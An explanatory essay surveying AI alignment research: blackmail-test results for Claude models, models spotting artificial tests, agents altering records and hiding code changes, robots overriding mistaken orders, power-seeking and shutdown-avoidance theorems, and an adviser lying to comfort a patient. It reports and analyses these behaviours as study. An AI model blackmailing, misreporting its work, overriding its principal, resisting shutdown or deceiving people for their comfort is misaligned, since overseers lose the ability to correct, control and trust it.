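Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in the company's test, compared with a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Training on examples of good behaviour was not enough. Mint's *Anthropic fixes its 'evil' AI problem, explains why Claude resorted to blackmail* reports that training Claude to give principled advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing the blackmail rate to 3%. It also reports that documents about the company's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, cut harmful conduct by more than a factor of three, although they were unrelated to the test scenario. The stories' success supports the role-play explanation, since they apparently counteracted the influence of earlier fiction.

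However, the perfect scores are hard to interpret. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it withheld full results from an expanded version of the test. The model had often written that it recognised the scenarios as artificial, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a growing problem for safety testing, as models more often distinguish tests from real use.

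A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog looked for harmful behaviour in a wider range of simulated deployments. It found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. Training that stops blackmail in a well-known scenario therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will be honest with its principal during ordinary work.

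## The robot that knows better than the person giving orders

A language model that keeps working on its maths problems after being told to stop may have misjudged which instruction mattered more. An agent can also disobey because the order is a mistake by the standards of the person who gave it. If the agent shares that person's utility function and makes fewer mistakes, it has a reason to decide for itself, and that reason gets stronger as the agent becomes more capable.

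Take a grower whose robot treats diseased plants. Each plant has one of two equally common infections, which need different treatments. The right treatment is worth 1 to her and to the robot, and the wrong one is worth 0. The robot identifies the infection correctly 95% of the time and she does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. She tells the robot which treatment to use, but it can use the other. Over 1,000 plants, the average result is:

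| | Grower right | Grower wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 760 | 190 |
| Robot wrong | 40 | 10 |

She and the robot disagree about 230 plants, or 23%, and the robot is right about 190 of those, or 83%. Overriding her every time therefore saves 150 more plants than following her orders. Her orders are still evidence, since the robot's confidence rises from 95% to about 99% when she agrees with it and falls to 83% when she disagrees. But 83% is still more than half, so the robot treats every plant as it would have without her orders.

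No matter how their mistakes overlap, the plants that only the robot gets right outnumber the plants that only she gets right by 150.

The robot would have a reason to listen to her if its confidence varied from plant to plant. Suppose it is 99% sure about 900 of the plants and only 59% sure about the other 100, which still averages 95%. It should then follow her on the uncertain 100, which raises the expected number of correct treatments from 950 to 971. Asking more people could also give it a reason to listen. If two growers as accurate as she is independently reach the same answer, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1, which is less than the robot's 19 to 1. If a third independently agreed, the odds would rise to 64 to 1, and the robot would defer to them.

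In the file deletion game, each side knew something the other needed, but here the robot is better than the grower at the same task. If she believes the 95% figure and hears the diagnosis in time, she will order whatever the robot recommends, and it will have no reason to override her. The conflict arises when she doubts the figure or decides without hearing the diagnosis.

### Learning from imperfect orders

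*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn its principal's goal from her orders. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either obeys or takes a different action. This is an assistance game in which the reward is a weighted sum of the action's features and only she knows the weights. She is "noisily rational", meaning she is more likely to order better actions but sometimes orders a worse one.

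The paper measures what the robot gains by using its own judgement as the autonomy advantage:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{human's order})]$$

For the grower's robot, the advantage Δ is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of 0. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot averages over its beliefs about the weights and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its Δ is never negative, because it can always choose to follow the order. Complete obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. As the robot sees more orders, it learns the weights and eventually obeys only when the order is the best action. If the human is erratic, the robot can eventually gain more over obedience, but it learns more slowly from her orders.

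These results assume that the robot considers every feature the person giving orders cares about. Suppose a robot that books flights considers only price and duration. One flight is cheap and short, another is expensive and long, and a third is halfway between them on both. No weights on price and duration make the third flight the best, so the robot won't book it, even if it is her first order. She may have chosen it because it is the only direct flight.

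In simulations where the robot's model lacked some of the features people care about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model had extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

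Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. It uses a robot that applies maximum likelihood estimation, adopting whichever weights make the human's orders most probable. Such a robot obeys a first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed that order if it had come first. It should almost always find that it would have. If it finds otherwise too often, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot earned more reward than the same robot without the test when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

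The test can only detect an omission that affects the orders given during the trial. If the first ten trips offered only direct flights, the booking robot would pass and then start overruling its owner when connecting flights appeared. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make sure the robots err on the side of obedience.

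### Delegating to an informed ally

A principal who knew that her agent shared her goals and was right more often than she was would choose to hand over the decisions. Economists have studied when she should do this if the goals match only partly. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can reverse any proposal, but if she knows much less than her subordinate and their aims are close enough, she approves what he proposes because she might pick something worse. A grower who accepts every diagnosis her robot makes has formal authority over the treatments, but the robot has real authority.

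In their model, a boss and her subordinate both put effort into finding out which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability E. She gets a share α of her best payoff if his favourite project goes ahead, and he gets a share β of his if hers does. If she keeps the right to decide, his research affects the outcome only when hers fails, so successful research is worth (1 − E)b to him, where b is the value of his favourite project. If he has the right to decide, it is worth (1 − βE)b. The second amount is larger whenever β is below 1, so he works harder when she can't overrule him.

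Suppose E and β are both 0.5, and effort is just hard enough for the agent that he learns the answer with probability 0.5 if the principal keeps authority and 0.75 if she delegates it. If her best payoff is 1, keeping authority gives her 0.5 + 0.25α and delegating gives her 0.75α + 0.125. She should delegate if α is above 0.75.

If α and β are both 1, the two arrangements are worth the same. The subordinate loses nothing when he is overruled, since his boss picks the project he would have picked. The loss of initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model therefore comes from the conflict over projects. But people who agree completely about the goal may still work less if someone else will probably find the answer.

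In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) apply the model to a firm where an AI does the boss's research and a human is the subordinate. They find that a better AI can leave the firm worse off even if the human's goals match the firm's, because the human tends to put in less effort, or "fall asleep at the wheel". With the simplest cost of effort, a human working alone always finds the best project, but a human working with an AI that finds it half the time also finds it only half the time, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds falls to 75%. The firm may therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or one whose recommendations the human dislikes enough to do the research personally.

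This loss arises because the firm doesn't subtract the human's effort from its utility. If it did, and a project were worth 1 to both, the total would be 0.5 without the AI and 0.625 with it. An agent that shared a principal's whole utility function would count the effort she saves as a benefit.

The grower has even less reason to make an effort. Diagnosing plants takes attention, and her diagnoses never change a treatment. If she stops looking closely, she loses nothing as long as the robot works properly, but she won't be able to notice when it malfunctions.

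She could instead ask the robot for its information and make the decision herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by relying on what it tells her, unless their conflict is large compared with her uncertainty. Suppose the right setting of a dial is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, only the agent knows it, and the agent wants the dial set 0.1 too high. Her loss is the square of the error. If she delegates, she loses 0.01. If she asks, the agent has a reason to exaggerate, so it can credibly tell her only whether the right setting is above or below 0.3, and her average loss is about 0.03. Without any conflict, the agent can credibly report the exact setting, so asking works as well as delegating.

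Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this with a model in which the threat of a veto leads the agent to drop poor proposals it would otherwise carry out. If such proposals are common enough, the veto is better than delegation, however small the conflict is.

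### How much doubt justifies keeping the decision

The grower may be unsure that the robot has her utility function at all. Let m be the probability that it doesn't, and suppose that a mismatched robot always chooses the wrong treatment. Letting the robot decide is then worth 0.95(1 − m), and deciding herself is worth 0.80. The two are equal when

$$m = 1 - \frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 0.16$$

If she thinks a mismatch is more likely than about 16%, she should keep the decision. Other assumptions give different thresholds:

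| Assumption changed | Break-even probability of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A mismatched robot is right half the time | 33% |
| A matched robot never errs | 20% |
| The grower is right 90% of the time | 5% |
| Each mistake by a mismatched robot costs ten times as much as an ordinary one | 1.5% |

Making the robot more capable barely raises the threshold, which depends far more on the size of the possible damage. Even a matched robot that never errs can save her only from her own mistakes, which she makes in 20% of her choices, so if a mismatched robot always chooses wrongly, the threshold can't exceed 20%.

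The robot's recommendations can change her estimate quickly. A matched robot disagrees with her 23% of the time, and one that always chooses wrongly disagrees 80% of the time. If she starts with a 10% doubt, one disagreement raises it to about 28%, enough for her to take back the next decision. One agreement lowers it to about 3%. But a robot whose goal differs from hers only in rare situations will agree with her as often as a matched one until such a situation comes up.

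A robot that is certain of its goal overrides the principal whether or not she shares that goal, so she has to secure the right to decide before they disagree. Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise in which the agent can start without approval and the principal can stop it later. Because stopping it involves some loss, she intervenes only when a lot is at stake. This compromise is less useful when the harm is immediate or irreversible.

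### The value of deciding for oneself

So far the grower has cared only about her plants. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI can do what people intend and still harm them by reducing their control over their own future. They define agency as the continued availability of achievable goals that promote a person's well-being. They propose that an AI maximise expected human approval plus a separate term for agency, with an extra penalty whenever an action makes any goal less attainable. Without that penalty, a large gain on one goal could make up for losing another altogether.

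The problem appears in a simulation of a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions with the same average reward. Random influences shift how much she values each action, but she still chooses all four over 10,000 steps. An AI then recommends whichever action it estimates she values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that action's value to her. This effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing a single action almost all the time. If the AI can shift her values only up to a fixed limit, she keeps choosing the other actions too.

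The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, so it can't show how strongly real recommendations do this. The simulated person also earns more reward with the AI than without it, so she has lost something only if having the other options matters to her.

An obvious reply is that if choosing the treatment herself matters to the grower, her complete utility function already includes it. If that choice is worth more than 0.15 per plant to her, a robot that shares her whole utility function will follow her orders, even the mistaken ones. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that advanced AI systems have to treat agency as a separate and primary goal, because most safety methods rely on people's evaluations, and people can feel in control when they aren't.

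The reply is correct about an agent that has the complete function. But the value to the grower of deciding for herself may be hard to see in any single decision. Suppose the robot could take over up to 1,000 of her decisions, raising her utility by 0.15 on each, and that losing k of them lowers her utility by k²/4,000. Losing the first barely affects her. Taking over 300 is best for her, with a net gain of 22.5, but taking over all 1,000 leaves her 100 worse off. A robot that weighed each decision as if it were the first would take them all. The shared function has to score the whole pattern of who decides, and a designer who asks her about one decision at a time won't discover that.

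A separate agency term is one way to keep designers from forgetting this. But if the penalty is heavier than her own concern for her agency, the robot will leave her with chores she would gladly give up. People may fail to notice effects on their agency, so Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems increasingly to evaluate those effects themselves, which would mean an AI judging how much a person needs to decide.

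### What people hand over

People may lose much of the control that Mitelut and colleagues worry about without any agent overriding them. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, and for those in which users left moral judgements or value-laden actions to the AI. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

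In one group of conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic partner, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and came back for more. Some later regretted sending the AI's drafts and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

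Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who accepts a doctor's advice, or forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS, may be living entirely by their own values. By this standard, the grower loses nothing important by leaving the diagnoses to her robot, but she would lose something important if she let it decide whether she should keep growing plants.

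*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. It also cites work by Landes and colleagues, who found that people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Expecting a good justification is sensible, but it protects people less against an AI that can argue well for a mistaken conclusion.

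Users' ratings are a poor guide to how much they value making their own decisions. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. An agent that learned its principal's utility function from such ratings would conclude that she wants it to decide for her. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting desire to defer, but users would give the same ratings if they liked the answers at first and regretted them later.

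## The agent that keeps options open

The grower's robot had to treat each plant immediately, but an agent that can delay a decision may first gather money, access, time or other resources it would need for any of several outcomes. If the agent shares its principal's utility function, how strongly it pursues these resources depends on how much it already knows about what she wants.

Suppose an assistant is finding a flat for its principal. It can sign the lease on flat A today, or reserve flats B, C and D and choose among them next week. The assistant knows nothing about her taste, so it treats the four flats' values to her as independent, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. Signing is then worth 1/2 on average. The highest of three such values averages 3/4, so reserving is worth 3/4 on average if the assistant learns which of the three she likes best before choosing. Reserving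 is also better for three quarters of her possible tastes, because each of the four flats is equally likely to be the best and three of them are reserved.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of count into a theorem. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves step by step among a set of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with the present one. They define the power of a state s as

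$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

R is a reward function, V* is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent with that function can get starting from s, and the average is over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. For an agent that has taken flat A for good, V* is R(A)/(1 − γ), so the formula reduces to R(A), which averages 1/2. For an agent that has reserved three flats, the formula gives 3/4 for any γ. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and it need not involve control over other people.

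The theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such an agent cares only about the share of its time that it ends up spending in each state, which we can call its final pattern. The theorem compares a large set of final patterns with a small one, under two conditions:

- The large set contains a copy of the small one. In other words, some way of swapping states in pairs turns every pattern in the small set into a pattern in the large set.
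- The patterns in the two sets share no states with any other pattern that is best for some reward function.

Any reward function can be rearranged so that the same rewards go to different states. At least as many of these rearrangements favour the large set as favour the small one. If the large set also has a pattern outside its copy of the small set that is best for some reward function, then for at least one reward function, more rearrangements favour the large set than the small one.

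In the example of the flats, swapping A and B turns the small set {A} into {B}, which is part of the large set {B, C, D}. The values 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 can be assigned to the four flats in 24 ways. The 0.9 goes to a reserved flat (B, C or D) in 18 of these and to flat A in the other 6.

Being shut down is like flat A, because an agent can never leave it. So if staying on can lead to several lasting outcomes, most reward functions favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends these results from optimal agents to any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

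A move that leads to more power can be the worse choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second move is optimal for two thirds of goals. The agent can reach three outcomes from the first state and only two of them from the second, but it reaches those two sooner by going through the second.

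### When the goal belongs to the principal

If the assistant knows that its principal values flat A at 0.9 and the others at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, it signs for A. Eighteen of the 24 ways to arrange these values among the flats favour reserving, but none of those 18 matches her actual values. A theorem about most goals therefore doesn't show what an agent will do if it knows and shares her goal. It is more useful to someone who has to guess an agent's goal.

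A result that holds for all goals would also apply to an agent that shares its principal's utility function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome some probability. Suppose one position offers every lottery that another does and extends the range a little in every direction. Tarsney proves that any expected-utility maximiser will prefer the position with the larger range unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

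An assistant that knows its principal's utility function perfectly can still have a reason to raise money. Suppose a bigger deposit would increase the chance of securing whichever flat she chooses from 80% to 95%. If she chooses flat A, worth 0.9 to her, and gets flat B, worth 0.6, when A falls through, the bigger deposit increases her expected utility by 0.15 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.045.

An assistant that doesn't know her taste has a further reason to keep options open. It has to plan for every goal she might have, so it will give up as much as 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 of her utility to keep three flats available. The same kind of uncertainty led the agent in the off-switch game to leave the decision with the human. In both cases the agent gains by delaying a choice until it can use what the human knows. Designers who keep an agent uncertain so that it will defer may therefore also give it a reason to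 gather resources.

This gain depends on the assistant learning something in the meantime. If it will never find out which flat she prefers, it will have to pick blindly from the three, which is worth 1/2, the same as signing today. It could also learn sooner, by asking her before it does anything:

| What the assistant does | Average value before costs |
|---|---|
| Signs for A without asking | 0.50 |
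| Reserves three flats and learns her taste later | 0.75 |
| Asks about A, then signs if she values it above 0.75 and otherwise reserves | 0.78 |
| Asks about all four and takes the best | 0.80 |

Once the principal has told the assistant what she thinks of all four flats, it has no reason to hold more than one. But if it can reserve flats for free, asking first raises the average by only 0.05, so even a small loss from interrupting her will lead it to reserve three flats instead. If reserving costs her 0.10, asking first is worth 0.15. Charging the agent for spare options thus gives it more reason to ask. When options are free, it has little reason to ask early, although the principal might have liked to hear about the plan.

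Asking her doesn't help if she won't know which flat she wants until she has seen them. Holding several flats is then a sensible way to serve her, and a careful human assistant would do the same.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Critics of the wider argument that almost any advanced AI would seek power mostly consider agents whose goals are unknown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires, and asks what she would probably do. He distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to her from the claim that it would be rational for her to pursue it. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources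 would delay the delivery. Even having more options can be a burden, since choosing takes longer and people with fewer options may become resentful.

Gallow finds that random desires bias Sia towards leaving less to chance, preserving her desires and having more choices later. They don't make her more likely than not to promote her own survival, improve her own mind or acquire resources. As an example of the bias against chance, someone with random tastes who chooses between flat A, flat B and a coin toss between C and D will prefer the toss about 29% of the time, rather than a third, because averaging the values of two flats makes a very high value less likely.

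A bias towards later choices is compatible with even odds elsewhere. A random taste is equally likely to favour signing for A or signing for B, and it is more likely to favour reserving only because three of the four complete plans begin that way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accordingly reply in *Misalignment or misuse?* that Gallow mostly studies one-off decisions, whereas they expect dangerous power-seeking to involve a sequence of them.

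Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents can pursue power to different degrees. Many people want money, fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he thinks Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show this. The theorems support a claim about avoiding shutdown, but it is a conjecture that agents would also take resources from everyone else.

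His next objection concerns how the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states. There the agent can, for example, count different numbers of sheep, but it can never leave. If the network is large enough, going there is the best choice under most reward functions. The flats example can be changed in the same way. If signing for A comes with a choice of five paint colours, five of the eight outcomes involve flat A, and signing is the best choice for a random goal 62.5% of the time. Either designers can solve the shutdown problem by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland's states as nearly the same. In the second case, counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do about shutdown.

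Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging their goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of those preferences rank a crime first, but he was never likely to have such preferences, and an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training might also be unlikely to have them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that one without bad incentives may be hard to find.

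These last two objections are much weaker against the assistant that is unsure of its principal's taste. It averages over what it believes she might want instead of counting rearrangements, so if it believes she hardly cares about paint, the colours add almost no value. For the same reason, three nearly identical flats are worth little more to it than one.

How many options the assistant keeps open depends on how quickly the benefit of adding another one shrinks. With n flats on the list, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Going from one flat to two adds 0.17, but going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01. If each reservation costs the principal 0.02, the assistant should stop at six. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, just as a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals. Sharadin,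 in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines what it means to promote a goal. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's summary, he concludes that extreme accumulation doesn't generally promote a goal better than moderate accumulation.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that developers have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space. For example, a landlord who wants to own as many flats as possible, rather than just one to live in, may value the hundredth as much as the first. An assistant that shares the landlord's utility function has, like the landlord, no natural stopping point.

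Tarsney's verdict is mixed. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every pair of situations, which one a random agent will tend to choose. For example, an applicant might choose between two housing lotteries for the four flats. One lets the applicant rule out one flat and gives an equal chance of each of the other three. The other gives a 1/2 chance of a flat the applicant names and a 1/6 chance of each of the rest.

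| Applicant | Strike out one flat | Name one flat |
|---|---|---|
| Values three flats at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one flat at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to pursue the best, so which power is more useful depends on the agent. Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. He expects this to tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless getting it would take great sacrifices or they can already expect to do very well without it. If future agents live among many rivals and none can hope to dominate, he thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting their behaviour.

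### People outside the shared function

Power that serves the principal can still harm other people. While the assistant holds three flats for a week, three other families may be waiting for somewhere to live. Reserving the flats gains the principal 0.25, but if waiting costs each family 0.2, it costs the families 0.6 in total. An assistant with her utility function gives that cost only as much weight as she does, so it reserves the flats if she weighs a stranger's loss at less than about two fifths of her own. The earlier limit of six flats also disappears if other people bear the cost of each reservation and she doesn't care about them.

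Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the extreme case of AGI, which they define as AI that is better than humans at virtually every cognitive task. They argue that if a misaligned AGI could dominate humanity, the people who control an aligned one could use it to dominate everyone else. These people might take power covertly, or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. A misaligned system would be less useful for this, because its operators couldn't rely on it to carry out their plans. An aligned system would use only means its operators would have chosen, but that would make no difference to the people they rule.

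Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that current alignment techniques often make misuse easier. Training a model to be helpful and honest, for example, makes it more useful to someone who wants dangerous information, although training it to be harmless works against this. They don't claim that alignment makes misuse easier by definition. A system could serve everyone whose interests count morally, or it could be aligned well enough to avoid taking over without doing everything its operators want. They recommend better governance, models that are harder to manipulate, and stronger methods of controlling AI.

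The principal herself is at risk if her goals later stop matching the agent's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an agent statically aligned if its goals agree with someone's current goals, and dynamically aligned if they will keep agreeing when that person's goals change. Suppose the assistant has a fixed copy of the principal's taste, and her taste then reverses, so that a flat once worth 0.9 to her is now worth 0.1. The flat it picks from the three reserved ones will be worth 1/4 to her on average, whereas flat A, taken without choosing, would be worth 1/2. With nine flats to pick from, the average falls to 1/10. Having more options increases both the agent's usefulness while the goals match and the harm it does if they stop matching, so the chance of a mismatch matters more as the agent gathers options.

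Such an agent may also resist an update if Gallow is right that rational agents tend to preserve their desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require them to.

### Giving the options to the human

The assistant could reserve the flats in the principal's name and let her choose. If she knows her taste, she gets the same 3/4 on average, and a mismatch between the assistant's goals and hers can no longer spoil the final choice. Some researchers have proposed giving the agent the objective of maximising the human's power, which would require it to know much less about her goals.

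The usual measure of a person's options is empowerment, the most information her actions could carry about what she will observe a fixed number of steps later. In a simple world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of results she can reach, so a choice of three flats gives her log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and a single flat gives her 0. Turner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents that maximised a human's empowerment behaved helpfully, while agents that minimised it in a two-player game behaved like adversaries.

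They also criticise the measure because the choice of the number of steps is arbitrary. In one of their examples, the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. In another, two situations get the same score although only one of them lets the agent pursue an early reward and a late one independently.

A more practical difficulty is that an agent that cared only about empowerment would want the principal to keep looking at flats for ever, because signing a lease reduces her empowerment from 1.6 bits to 0. It would also value three flats that she hates as highly as three that she loves. To avoid both problems, the agent has to know something about what she wants, and the measure was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

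Increasing one person's options can reduce another's, but Tarsney points out that it doesn't have to. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will disempower others.

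Flats are rivalrous, because two households can't both have the same one. Suppose two people with independent tastes need homes and only the four flats are available:

| Arrangement | First person's average | Second person's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's agent reserves all four | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| First person's agent reserves three | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Each person has two | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
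| Nobody reserves; the first person picks, then the second | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.55 |

An agent that maximises the first person's empowerment reserves all four flats, leaving the second person with none. Maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment doesn't solve the problem, because the agent is then indifferent between giving one person all four flats (2 + 0 = 2 bits) and giving each person two (1 + 1 = 2 bits).

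If the first person can choose first, she gains nothing from having her agent reserve all four flats. She averages 0.80 either way, and if nobody reserves anything, the second person can still expect 0.75. But if she might have to choose second, reserving all four protects her from losing the flat she likes best. An agent that shares her utility function and gives no weight to the other person will therefore reserve them.

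## The doctor and the anxious patient

An agent often knows things that its principal doesn't, and if her beliefs affect her utility directly, it may have a reason to lie to her even though it shares her utility function. For example, a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants may have a reason to tell him something false. In Garber and colleagues' file deletion game, messages solved the problem because two parties with the same payoff have no reason to lie to each other, but that reasoning fails when the principal's beliefs are part of the payoff.

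### How bias limits what an adviser can say

The standard economic model of advice starts from a conflict of interest. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender observes the state of the world, θ, and sends a message without penalty. The receiver hasn't seen θ and chooses an action, a, that affects them both. Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver loses (θ − a)², and the sender loses (θ + b − a)². The sender's ideal action is therefore higher than the receiver's by b, the bias.

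Suppose θ is the amount of physiotherapy a patient needs, and his clinic would like him to have b more. As with Dessein's dial, the better-informed side has a reason to exaggerate, and Crawford and Sobel show that the clinic can credibly tell him only which of several intervals contains θ. At the boundary between two intervals, the clinic has to be indifferent between the two messages, which gives

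$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

where θₙ is the nth boundary. Each interval is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. For the dial, b was 0.1 and the intervals were 0.3 and 0.7 wide. The intervals have to fit between 0 and 1, so a smaller bias leaves room for more of them.

| Bias b | Most messages the clinic can credibly use | Patient's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |
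| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0 | one for every value of θ | 0 |

With no bias, complete honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. But for any bias, including zero, there is also an equilibrium that economists call babbling, in which the clinic conveys nothing. If the patient ignores what the clinic says, the clinic gains nothing by matching its words to the facts, and if its words don't match the facts, he is right to ignore them. Babbling leaves two parties who share a goal worse off than honesty would, so they would presumably avoid it if they could agree on how to communicate.

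### A concerned expert

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much an informed party should tell someone whose utility depends on his beliefs. Kőszegi (2006), in *Emotional Agency*, extends their model to advice that also guides a decision. In his model, the adviser has the same utility function as the listener, a weighted sum of what will happen to the listener and how the listener feels now about what he expects to happen.

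For a doctor and her patient, the influence diagram has two paths from what she says to the utility they share:

message → patient's belief → treatment → utility

message → patient's belief → utility

If the upper path were the only one, the doctor would want the patient's belief to be accurate, because an accurate belief leads him to the right treatment. The lower path gives her a reason to make his belief cheerful whether or not it is accurate.

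Suppose half of patients are ill. Treatment is worth 3 to an ill patient and −1 to a well one, and the patient decides whether to have it. He also gets comfort worth 4 times the probability he gives to being well. If the doctor tells an ill patient the truth, he takes the treatment but has no comfort, so he gets 3 in total. If she tells him he is well and he believes her, he skips the treatment but gets comfort worth 4, so a doctor who shares his utility function will lie to him.

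A patient who understands the doctor's motives will expect this. If she tells everyone they are well, he learns nothing from hearing it and still thinks he has an even chance of being ill. He takes the treatment, because it is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average.

| | Average comfort | Average value of treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor has committed herself to honesty | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Doctor conveys nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
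| Doctor says "well" to everyone and they believe her | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Average comfort is 2 in both of the first two rows, and no other policy could change this if patients interpret the doctor's words correctly. If half of them are ill, the probabilities they assign to being well must average one half, so reassurance can raise some patients' hopes only by lowering others'. The doctor's attempt to comfort her patients therefore leaves their average comfort unchanged and makes their treatment worse.

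The doctor stays honest without any commitment if the treatment is worth more than 4 to an ill patient, because a lie then does more harm than good even if the patient believes it. If the treatment is worth 3.5, she can still be partly honest, lying to one ill patient in seven. A patient who hears that he is well is then 87.5% sure of it. His comfort is worth 3.5, the same as the treatment, so she has no reason to lie more or less often. The average total is 3.5, compared with 3.75 under committed honesty and 3.25 under babbling.

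The doctor also has to know how much her patient values comfort, and his choices may not show it. Caplin and Leahy find that she can't determine how much to tell him from a utility function inferred from his choices in the standard way. In the example, the patient takes the treatment whenever he thinks the chance of illness is above 25%, and he would give up to 0.5 for an honest diagnosis. Both figures would be the same if he placed no value on comfort. An AI that learned his utility function only from choices like these, as it might in an assistance game, would never learn how much he values comfort, which is what gives the doctor a reason to lie.

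### Too much hope

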